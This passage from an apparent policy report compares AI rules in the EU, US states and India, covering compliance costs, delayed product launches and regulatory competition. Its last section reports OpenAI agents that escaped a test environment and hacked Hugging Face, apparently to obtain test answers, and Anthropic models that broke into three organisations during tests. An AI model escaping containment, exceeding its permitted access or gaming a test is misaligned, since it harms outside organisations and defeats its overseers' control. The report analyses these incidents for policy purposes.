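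Colorado's 2024 AI Act took an approach similar to the EU's. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). In May the state replaced the law with a narrower one that drops the duty to prevent discrimination and concentrates on informing people about automated decisions (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

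The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires the company to tell the Denver retailer what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, how it can fail and how a person should review its results. The company must also tell the retailer about significant updates. The retailer has the duties towards applicants, and must tell them in advance that it uses the tool. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a review by a trained person who doesn't simply accept the ranking, although the retailer only has to offer this review where it is "commercially reasonable".

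For the sale in Mumbai, the company has no AI-specific duties, only those under data protection and other general laws. The national guidelines recommend testing for bias and publishing transparency reports but don't require either.

The German sale requires the most work from the company, and the technical documentation for it would contain nearly everything the Denver retailer needs. Colorado's law does more for rejected applicants in one respect, because the retailer must send them an explanation without being asked, whereas under the AI Act they have to request one. An employer with offices in both places could meet both requirements by sending every rejected applicant an explanation.

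The company also has a reason to keep its German test results for use in Colorado. Courts there can still hold both the developer and the employer liable for discrimination, each in proportion to its fault. Neither can pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other by contract. Evidence that the company looked for bias and corrected it would help its defence.

### Duplicate, stricter or incompatible?

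A duty is duplicate if a single document or procedure can satisfy it in several places. If one rule is stricter than the others, a company can comply everywhere by meeting the strictest. If the rules are incompatible, a company can't comply everywhere with a single approach.

| Difference | Type | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and release reports | Duplicate | One full document can serve the EU, with a redacted version for the states |
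| Contents of incident reports | Duplicate | The EU report contains almost everything the states ask for |
| Documentation for the hiring tool | Duplicate | The EU file covers most of what Colorado requires |
| Reporting deadlines | Stricter | Reporting by the earliest deadline satisfies the others |
| Model thresholds and kinds of risk | Stricter | The EU covers more of both |
| Outside evaluators | Stricter | Required by the EU code and Illinois, optional in California and New York |
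| Explanations for rejected applicants | Stricter | Colorado requires them without a request |
| Software that reads applicants' emotions | Stricter | The EU bans it, so the company can leave the feature out |
| Bias testing and sensitive data | Stricter | Compatible if the company chooses its methods carefully |
| US procurement rules and EU duties on social harms | Possibly incompatible | Depends on how officials interpret "ideological" |
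| Classified information in EU incident reports | Possibly incompatible | US law may forbid what the EU code requires |
| The US ban on foreign access to two models | Incompatible | Non-US citizens could not use or inspect them |

#### Bias testing

The AI Act's rule on deleting data used to correct bias is compatible with Colorado's rule on keeping records. To check whether its tool is fair, the Bengaluru company may need to know applicants' ethnicity, and the AI Act requires it to delete that data after correcting any bias. Colorado requires companies to keep compliance records for at least three years, but the records its law mentions are version numbers, change logs and documentation. The company can therefore keep its test results and delete the sensitive data behind them.

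Correcting the bias is harder. Suppose the tool gives women lower scores, and the company responds by setting a lower pass mark for them. The US Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different pass marks, because of race or sex, so the Denver retailer would probably break the law by using the corrected tool. The AI Act requires the company to deal with the bias but doesn't prescribe this method, so the company could instead retrain the tool on better data or remove the information that caused the problem. One product can comply with both laws, but an engineer who knew only the European rules might build one that doesn't.

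#### Government contracts

An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. The models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", of which the order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Under the EU code, developers should consider risks to non-discrimination and democracy, and risks from hateful or radicalising content. A developer might reduce those risks by training its model to avoid stereotypes, but an American official could regard that training as ideological.

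The EU code and the American order don't contradict each other on paper. The code doesn't require any particular political answers, and the order applies only to models that the government buys, so a developer can give federal agencies a version with different instructions. The order also lets developers be open about value judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. Signatories of the EU code already include the system prompt in their model reports, so the same document could help them comply with both. The two would conflict if American officials objected to something built into the model during training, because a separate version would then be expensive.

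#### Security rules

The June 2026 directive that barred non-US citizens from two Anthropic models remains the clearest contradiction. It conflicted with inspection by European officials and with the EU code, whose signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. Anthropic could have looked for American evaluators, but European customers still could not have used the models. While the directive applied, Anthropic could obey both sides only by keeping the models out of the EU.

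US secrecy rules could cause a less obvious conflict with EU incident reporting. American intelligence officials now test some frontier models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. If a model caused a serious breach and the US government classified part of what it found, the developer might be unable to give the AI Office a full account. The code lets companies redact incident reports where EU law requires it, but has no similar provision for American law. The AI Office might accept an incomplete report, and the code's deadlines allow for exceptional circumstances. But the problem is likely to come up more often as more testing moves to security agencies.

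#### Personal data

Both companies in the two examples here need more staff and paperwork, but each could sell essentially the same product everywhere. *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), a Völkerrechtsblog essay by the law student Aryan Sharma, describes a much deeper conflict between European, American and Chinese rules, arguing that companies can't work smoothly under all three without fundamentally restructuring their operations. The two examples don't support such a broad claim for the EU, the United States and India.

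Sharma's argument is more convincing about personal data. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards. The Bengaluru company would run a similar risk if it ranked German applicants on computers in India. It could use approved contract terms to protect the data or keep a separate copy of the system in Germany. Many companies may choose the separate copy to be safe, so data protection law could split the product even though the AI rules don't.

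### Similar words, different enforcement

Comparing legal texts can make regimes look more alike than they are, because the same sentence has different effects under a strong regulator and a weak one. For example, signatories of the EU code promise a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, and the AI Office sees the full version, whereas California can't easily demand a better framework than the one a company chooses to publish. The maximum fine for the San Francisco company would be about $300 million, or 3% of its revenue, in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

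Even the two state laws differ in the frameworks they require, although the law firm Morrison Foerster describes these as identical. California's law requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A vague framework that satisfies California might therefore fail in New York, so a single document for both states would have to meet New York's stricter standard.

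Colorado is a more extreme example. Its law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure rules. If a company can still correct a violation, the attorney general must usually give it 60 days to do so. Legislators provided $46,190 for this work in the fiscal year the law takes effect, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time job, so enforcement may be slow.

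In India, by contrast, the legal texts understate the demands on developers. A developer with no formal duties may still have to answer to a ministry that can pressure companies at short notice, as it did with WhatsApp.

The objection is therefore largely right about how much protection the rules provide. Agreement that companies should publish safety frameworks doesn't guarantee that the frameworks are good. SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, found every developer it assessed "weak" or "very weak", with the best scoring 34%, according to CSIS. All of them had published safety frameworks.

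Differences in enforcement are less likely to stop a company from obeying every set of rules at once. A strict regulator makes compliance more expensive, but a company that satisfies it will usually satisfy a lenient one too. Enforcement creates a conflict only when two regulators interpret similar words in opposite ways, as they might with "bias" or "acceptable" risk. California must publish anonymised summaries of reported incidents from January 2027, and New York must do so from a year later, which should provide some evidence of how the rules work in practice.

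## What do incompatible rules cost companies, users and economies?

Estimates of the burden of AI rules often combine three kinds of cost. A company that sells a hiring tool in Germany has to test and document it under the AI Act, a cost it would bear even if every country had the same law. If it also sells in Colorado, it may have to prepare some of the same evidence again in another form. If it stays out of Colorado to avoid that work, it loses sales, and employers there can't buy the tool. Only the repeated work and the late or missing products result from differences between the laws. Most published figures cover only the cost of complying with the AI Act, so governments can't use them to estimate how much they would save by aligning their rules.

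### What it costs to comply with the AI Act

The most widely used figures come from a study the Commission paid for while drafting the Act. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) listed the tasks each proposed requirement would create. They estimated the hours for each task with a cost model from the German statistical office, then checked the results with companies and other experts. For an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, they estimated that the requirements would add €29,277, or about 17%. Human oversight and testing for robustness and accuracy made up nearly two-thirds of that.

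Companies would do some of this work anyway, since few customers want an inaccurate product. The researchers cut their estimates for 2025 by about 36% to account for this and for learning over time, which would bring the cost for one system to around €19,000. They estimated the total cost to the global AI industry at €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025, assuming that 10% of systems would be high-risk. They left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, which can be a large expense for a firm with no compliance staff.

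The Center for Data Innovation used the same study to estimate a much larger cost. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. CEPS, the think tank that led the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the main requirements cover only high-risk systems, and had ignored the work that companies already do. Correcting only the first mistake, with the 10% assumption, reduces €31 billion to about €3 billion. CEPS was defending its own work, but it was right that the 17% shouldn't apply to all AI investment, because systems such as spam filters don't need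 a conformity assessment.

Mueller's argument was stronger for small companies. He estimated that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000, or about 40% of its profits, to comply with the rules for one high-risk product. Most of this would go on a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The industry association DigitalEurope gave a similar figure, about €300,000 for a small firm's first AI product, in an open letter covered by ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*.

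CEPS replied that many companies already have a quality system and that one system can serve several products. Commission staff gave much the same reason for leaving the cost out of their impact assessment, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). A medical device maker will usually have such a system, but a start-up with a single hiring tool may not. The average cost across the industry can therefore be modest even when a newcomer's cost exceeds its development budget.

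The 10% assumption is also uncertain. Whittaker's *EU AI Act* summarises a survey of more than 100 European AI start-ups, suggesting that at least a third of systems could be high-risk. If so, the study's total would more than triple, to between €5 billion and €11 billion. But the start-ups were judging a draft of the law, written before legislators exempted many systems that perform only narrow tasks.

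For developers of the largest models, compliance seems to cost little compared with the model itself. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that a developer would invest about €2 billion in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and spend about €1.4 million on compliance, or 0.07% of the investment. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computation, the share rose to 1.34%. The estimates covered extra staff on San Francisco salaries, outside evaluators and documentation. The Future Society, a nonprofit, was campaigning for stricter rules at the time. It worked from Parliament's 2023 draft, so its figures omit some duties in the later Code of Practice. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be below 1% of the investment in the largest model.

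ITIF has since argued that the Act mainly burdens Americans. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, points out that American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and that of the 12 developers likely to have passed the EU's systemic-risk threshold, seven are American and only one is European. Nagrath also objects that the Act bases fines on worldwide turnover, most of which may have nothing to do with AI. Microsoft, for example, had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was on course for about $13 billion a year.

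The article contains no estimate of what American companies spend on compliance. These companies bear most of the cost largely because they make most of the sales. Chinese developers have the same duties when they sell in Europe, but pay less because they sell little there. The article's point about fines is stronger. Microsoft's maximum fine would be about $8.5 billion for most breaches and almost $20 billion for a banned practice, which is more than its AI business earns in a year. But a company can avoid fines by obeying the law, so the maximum fine is a risk and shouldn't be counted as a compliance cost.

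Nobody yet has good data on what companies spend to comply with the EU's rules on high-risk systems, because the EU postponed them. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators can learn from the Act, notes that the evidence conformity assessments would produce doesn't yet exist in mature form. Vienna.at's *New AI Rules* reports a survey by the data company CRIF, the consultancy EY and the events firm Business Circle, in which 64% of companies had done little or nothing to prepare, although 73% saw a great need to change their systems. CRIF and EY sell help with such problems, so they have an interest in publicising them.

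### The same fixed cost in every market

A company pays for a quality system or a legal review once, however many customers it has. If every market requires a separate one, the cost grows with the number of markets.

Suppose a small company and a large one sell similar hiring tools in three markets with different rules. In each market, a company must pay €250,000 to set up a quality system and €70,000 a year to run it, which is close to the estimates by Renda and colleagues. That comes to €600,000 per market over five years. The small company could sell €2 million a year at home and €500,000 in each of two foreign markets. The large company sells a thousand times as much in each. Before compliance costs, both keep 20% of sales as profit.

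| Over five years | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in all three markets before compliance | €3 million | €3 billion |
| Cost of complying separately in all three | €1.8 million | €1.8 million |
| That cost as a share of profit | 60% | 0.06% |
| Most profitable choice under separate rules | Sell only at home | Sell everywhere |
| Profit after compliance, separate rules | €1.4 million | €2.998 billion |
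| Profit after compliance, mutual recognition | €2.3 million | €2.999 billion |

The small company would earn €500,000 in each foreign market before compliance costs of €600,000, so it sells only in its home market. The cost is negligible for the large company, which then faces one fewer competitor abroad.

Under mutual recognition, foreign regulators would accept the approval from the company's home market. Suppose registration and translation still cost €50,000 per foreign market over the five years. The small company can now sell in all three markets, and its profit rises by €900,000, or 64%. The large company saves €1.1 million, or about 0.04% of its profit, and faces a new competitor in two markets. Large companies may therefore have less reason than small ones to want mutual recognition, even though they often complain about divergent rules.

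In this example, the €600,000 that the small company spends at home is the cost of regulation itself, which it would pay under any of these arrangements. Divergence between the rules costs it the other €900,000, and its potential customers abroad have one fewer supplier to choose from.

Fritz and Giardini, who run a Swiss project that tracks digital regulation, reach a similar conclusion about small firms. They compared 11 AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and found that governments turn the same OECD principles into different requirements. In their view, only large firms may be able to afford to operate everywhere, which would reduce competition. They did not measure compliance costs or how many companies had left a market.

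The example exaggerates the problem for the EU and the United States. A company can reuse much of its German paperwork in Colorado and adapt its quality system for less than it would cost to build a second one, and the American frontier AI laws spare small developers the heaviest duties. The assumption of separate fixed costs is more realistic where data-transfer rules lead a company to keep a copy of its system in each region.

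### Why AI products arrive late in Europe

The best evidence on delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Using public sources, GovAI judged that regulation, above all data protection law, was the main reason in 56 of the 68 cases. It attributed nine to other causes, such as a lack of computing power or language support.

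They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. But its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

The British comparison is useful because the UK kept broadly the same data protection law when it left the EU. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If that is right, European regulators could shorten delays by answering companies' questions sooner, without giving up the law's protections. Delays have already become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK.

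GovAI's data cover models, so they exclude products such as Apple's assistant. The table lists some of the best-known cases of both kinds.

| Product | Explanation at the time | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Concerns of the Irish data protection authority | Privacy law |
| Meta's multimodal Llama model, 2024 | "Unpredictable" European regulation, especially on data protection | Privacy law, and Meta's decision not to take the risk |
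| Apple Intelligence, late 2024 | Digital Markets Act | Competition law, and Apple's response to it |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator, late 2024 | European regulation in general | Unclear, but not the AI Act alone |
| Apple's Siri AI, 2026 | Digital Markets Act | Competition law, and Apple's response to it |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | US export controls | American security policy |

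Google postponed Bard after the Irish authority raised concerns, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Meta's dispute was over how to comply with the same law, as AFP reported on SpaceWar. Sora is harder to classify. A commentary in Fortune (2025) blamed Europe's legal landscape for its absence, but Sora was also missing from the UK, where the AI Act doesn't apply. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reported that the AI Act was cited for an OpenAI delay in 2024. None of the Act's duties had taken effect by then, so it could have mattered only if OpenAI was preparing for future rules.

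Apple's first AI features reached EU iPhones in April 2025, about six months after their original release (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). The dispute over Siri AI is easier to analyse because Apple withheld the assistant from European iPhones and iPads but offered it on Macs. The Digital Markets Act explains this difference, since it requires Apple to give rival assistants equal access to iPhones and iPads. The AI Act and privacy law can't account for it because they apply to Macs too.

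Apple said this would give other assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual rollout over 18 months. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption and that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because the law doesn't ban Siri AI but attaches a condition that Apple would rather not meet. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Apple is protecting its users' data or its own lead over rival assistants.

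According to CEPA, many European policymakers suspect that companies delay products to make a political point. GovAI's figures neither prove nor rule this out. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, more than twice the average for the four companies, although all four faced the same laws. Meta may have had more legal trouble because it wanted to train models on its users' posts. But it has also been the most openly hostile of the four to European rules, and was the only one that refused to sign the Code of Practice.

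How much users lose depends on how good the alternatives are. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, but European developers got access the same day as Americans. Other Europeans could use a slightly weaker chatbot in the meantime. A small company whose product depends on a particular model has more to lose.

ACT | The App Association, a trade group that gets much of its funding from Apple, surveyed more than 1,000 small technology firms and estimated that delays cost European ones an average of $109,000 to $375,000 a year. Most of that is savings the firms supposedly missed because they got AI tools late. To calculate the missed savings, the association multiplied a typical firm's operating costs by 85%, the share of firms that report any savings from AI. It should also have multiplied by the size of those savings,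 a median of 8.9%. With that correction, and every other assumption unchanged, the total falls to about $38,000 to $90,000.

The survey's other answers also suggest a smaller problem. In Europe, 58% of developers said that regulation had delayed their own launches, but so did 44% of American developers (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). Stricter European rules can therefore explain only part of the European figure. Most European firms that got AI tools late described the delay as minor.

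### Evidence from privacy law and services trade

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives some idea of what happens after a strict digital law starts. The Commission's forecast was of little help because, as the German MEP Axel Voss (2022) complained, it included what companies would save by following one law instead of different national ones, but not what they would spend to comply.

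For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce both app use and the value consumers get from apps by about a third. That estimate doesn't include the value of better privacy. It also relies heavily on the timing of the decline, some of which could be explained by other changes in the app market during those years.

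Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tested whether the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, favoured large companies. They tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. One week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining most. Much of the effect faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators were most active.

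Both studies measure the effect of a strict law, not of differences between laws. The gain for large suppliers fits the fixed-cost example, and small makers of hiring or education software could suffer in a similar way. But a loss of a third of AI products is unlikely, because many app developers earned almost nothing from their apps and could easily abandon them, while companies that sell high-risk AI mostly have paying business customers.

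Studies of services trade examine differing rules directly. Nordås (2016), in an OECD paper on its *Services Trade Restrictiveness Index*, calculated the share of rules that differed between each pair of countries in each sector. When that share was five percentage points lower, services exports were about 2.5% higher for countries with an average level of trade restrictions. Kox and Lejour (2005), in *Regulatory heterogeneity as obstacle for international services trade*, used a similar comparison of EU members to assess a plan to let firms work in other member countries largely under their home country's rules. They predicted that the plan would increase trade in commercial services between members by roughly 30% to 60%. The EU dropped that part of the plan, so nobody could test the prediction.

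These effects probably overstate what aligned AI rules would achieve. An architect or accountant may need a new licence and a local office in each country, whereas an AI developer can serve customers in all of them with one model. Countries with similar rules also tend to share a language or a legal tradition, and statistical controls may not fully remove that influence. The finding should apply best to AI in fields where countries already license practitioners, such as medicine and finance.

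### What the cost estimates leave out

Compliance estimates count what companies spend on tests and paperwork, but not the harm this work prevents. Renda and colleagues called discrimination perhaps the most widely documented risk of AI to fundamental rights, yet their totals include no savings from reducing it. Those savings are hard to estimate because rejected applicants rarely learn that a biased tool was responsible.

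It is easier to calculate how large the benefits would have to be to cover the costs. The study's upper estimate of compliance costs, €3.3 billion a year, is about €7 for each person in the EU. For a hiring tool that assesses 100,000 applicants, compliance at €29,277 would cost 29 cents per applicant. The Dutch government has had to spend billions of euros compensating parents after its tax authority, partly using a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of them of childcare benefit fraud. The AI Act might not have prevented that scandal, in which officials and harsh laws also played a large part, but preventing one failure of that size would pay for a year or more of compliance.

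Companies can also benefit from rules. An employer may be more willing to buy a hiring tool from an unknown start-up if the start-up has had to document its tests. In ACT | The App Association's survey of small firms, *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), 10% mentioned privacy protection as a positive effect of regulation, and 9% mentioned compliance costs as a concern. European companies also need technical expertise more than they need a lack of rules in order to use AI. In a Eurostat survey covered by Euronews (2026), a lack of such expertise stood out among the reasons medium-sized and large businesses had not adopted it.

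These benefits justify spending money on regulation, but not on duplication. If a second regulator wants the same test results in a different format, the company pays again without making anyone safer. If it asks for a test that the first regulator omitted, the extra cost may be worthwhile. Delays have more mixed effects, since the privacy law that kept Meta's model out of Europe also gives Europeans some control over how companies use their personal data.

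The European Commission (2025) wants to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized businesses, by the end of 2029. This target doesn't distinguish between useful requirements and duplicate ones, so the Commission could meet it by removing either.

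## Does regulatory divergence make AI less safe?

There is little evidence so far of a "race to the bottom" over frontier models, in which governments competing for AI companies cut useful safety rules along with needless paperwork. The possibility of such a race is the most common reason for thinking that regulatory divergence is dangerous, but developers can't escape the EU's rules by moving, and in 2026 the United States, the EU and India all became more concerned about these models. A more immediate problem is that a company may have no clear duty to report an incident, and the various regulators investigating it may not see each other's evidence. This appears to have happened after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

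### The race to the bottom in numbers

The argument that divergence makes AI less safe starts with regulatory arbitrage, moving an activity to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules. If developers can do this, or convincingly threaten to, governments will relax their rules or postpone new ones for fear of losing jobs, tax revenue and influence over an important technology. The argument also assumes that harm from AI crosses borders. Otherwise a government with weak rules would bear all the harm and have a good reason to tighten its rules.

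Suppose two governments, A and B, each choose strict or lax rules for frontier models. If both are strict, each country gets 10 points. If only one is lax, it takes investment worth 4 points from the other. Each lax government also creates risks that lower both countries' scores by 3 points. So if only A is lax, A gets 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 and B gets 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. If both are lax, no investment moves, and each gets 10 − 3 − 3 = 4.

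| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| A is lax | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

A gets one more point by being lax whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose lax rules and end up with 4 points each, although both would prefer 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It arises because each government compares the investment at stake (4) with the extra harm at home (3) and ignores the harm it causes abroad. The race would end if the harm each government counts were greater than the investment at stake.

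| Change to the example | A's points if B is strict | A's points if B is lax | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Strict 10, lax 11 | Strict 3, lax 4 | Lax |
| Moving doesn't escape the rules, so only 1 point of investment moves | Strict 10, lax 8 | Strict 6, lax 4 | Strict |
| All 6 points of harm stay in the country with lax rules | Strict 10, lax 8 | Strict 6, lax 4 | Strict |
| A lax country pays the other 2 points in compensation | Strict 10, lax 9 | Strict 5, lax 4 | Strict |
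| Each lax country costs both countries 5 points instead of 3 | Strict 10, lax 9 | Strict 1, lax 0 | Strict |

Governments can also stay strict because they expect to deal with each other for years. If A relaxes its rules and B responds by permanently relaxing its own, A gains one point in the first year and loses six in every later year. The later losses deter A only if B can find out about the change, which is hard when enforcement is secret.

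Governments' beliefs about how much investment would move also matter. If only 1 point would move but both governments think 4 would, they will relax their rules anyway. A developer can therefore benefit from threatening to leave even if it would never do so.

### Can developers leave?

The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, so a developer that moved from Paris to San Francisco would have the same duties. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," the lawyer Elisabetta Righini said in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. To avoid those duties, the developer would have to give up its European customers. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the draft Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

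A developer can still choose where to do its research. The Act mostly doesn't apply to a model until the provider puts it on the market, so a company can run its riskiest tests in another country and bring only the finished model to Europe. Most leading developers already do this, simply because they are based in the United States.

A company can also stay in the market and cooperate slowly. *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic had held four or five meetings without discussing access. In June, after the EU had sought access for months, Anthropic agreed to share Mythos. The Commission could not enforce the rules at that time.

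Research on other industries suggests that regulatory competition is strongest where companies can move the regulated activity and keep their customers. *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) studied 21 OECD countries from 1982 to 1999 and found that governments responded to each other's tax rates. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) found that banks moved money to countries with fewer regulations, although mostly to those with strong legal protection for property and lenders.

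The evidence on pollution is mixed. Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995) reviewed studies of American manufacturing and found little sign that environmental rules had badly damaged its competitiveness abroad. But Greenstone (2002) found that US counties under stricter air pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, relative to other counties. A factory could avoid those rules by moving to a county with looser rules and still sell to the same customers.

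A company that sells an AI model in Europe must follow European rules wherever it is based, because those rules depend on where the customers are. Moving to another country is more likely to help it avoid rules on testing models internally. If a race to the bottom develops, it will probably affect the rules on research and internal use before those on products.

### Did American policy weaken rules elsewhere?

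The European Commission proposed delaying the EU's high-risk rules nine months after Vance attacked European regulation in Paris, so the delay looks at first like a response to the United States. The official reason was unfinished technical standards, but competitiveness clearly mattered as well. In an October 2026 debate, Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus with Michael McNamara, accused left-wing members of demanding more regulation while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

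There is less evidence that fear of angering the American government influenced the delay than that fear of falling behind American companies did. The postponed rules cover hiring tools and medical devices, many of them made by European firms that had lobbied for more time. The EU did not postpone the rules that matter most to OpenAI and Google. In July 2026 it fined Google $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, and Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs in response. The Commission still began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, with 38 extra staff for the AI Office, as McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

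The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive is harder to judge because it came in the same week as Vance's speech. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were very reluctant. The Commission has an interest in denying that it gave in to Washington, but the governments' reluctance is enough to explain the decision.

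India had its own reasons to regulate lightly, such as its desire for economic growth and a shortage of regulators. Large American investments may also have made ministers more cautious, but no one has shown that they changed any particular rule. In July 2026, India announced that it would draft an AI law, while the United States still relied on voluntary federal testing. Mythos and AI-assisted hacking seem to have led governments to expect more harm from AI, which can make strict rules the better choice even if they put some investment at risk.

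California comes closest to the pattern the theory predicts. OpenAI warned in 2024 that S.B. 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and later signed a weaker one. But the next states to act did not undercut California. New York set a shorter reporting deadline, and Illinois added compulsory audits.

### The case for different rules

The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis made the classic argument for regulatory diversity in 1932, writing that a single state could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Nobody yet knows whether audits, licences or published safety frameworks do most to prevent accidents with frontier models. The audits in Illinois should provide some evidence. A global treaty that fixed the rules in 2023 might have measured danger only by training computation, and every country would have had to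 renegotiate it together to change that.

Different rules also protect against one regulator's mistake. Suppose each regulator's test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a new model. If three regulators share one test, the chance that they all miss the flaw is 20%. If they use three independent tests, it falls to 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Once one regulator finds the flaw, the developer will probably fix it everywhere, because it sells the same model in all three markets.

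The advantage of separate tests disappears if the developer fixes the flaw only where a regulator requires it. If each test has an 80% chance of catching the flaw, the chance that at least one of the three misses it is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 49%, compared with 20% for a single shared test. If the flaw lets the model attack computers anywhere in the world, leaving it unfixed in one country exposes everyone, so separate tests are more than twice as risky as a shared one. Real tests are not independent, because regulators copy each other and consult the same experts, so both the benefit and the danger are smaller than calculated here.

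Regulatory diversity therefore works well for risks such as biased hiring tools, because the harm falls mostly on applicants in one place, a court can compensate them, and legislators can correct the law. It works badly for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or one that copies itself beyond its developer's control. Other countries can't protect themselves from such a model by having better rules, and changing the law afterwards can't undo a catastrophe. Even for milder harms, governments learn from each other only if they publish what went wrong.

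### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to METR's review (summarised in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, Washington Examiner, 2026). They accessed five customer datasets. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests.

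OpenAI was slow to find out what its agents had done. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which relays a Reuters investigation, dates the first escape attempt to 9 July and the attacks to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had hacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI staff found the evidence in their own logs on the weekend of 18–19 July, and the two companies spoke on 20 July. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI disputes parts of the Reuters account, and OpenAI (2026) says its own security team discovered the activity.

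| | First known information | Main formal steps | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal authorities | Hugging Face told the FBI by 20 July; a White House adviser had a briefing by 23 July | Senate investigation opened in September | Voluntary testing scheme; bills in Congress |
| California | The attorney general says his office was involved "since the start" | Subpoena on 30 September; lawsuit on 16 November | Case pending |
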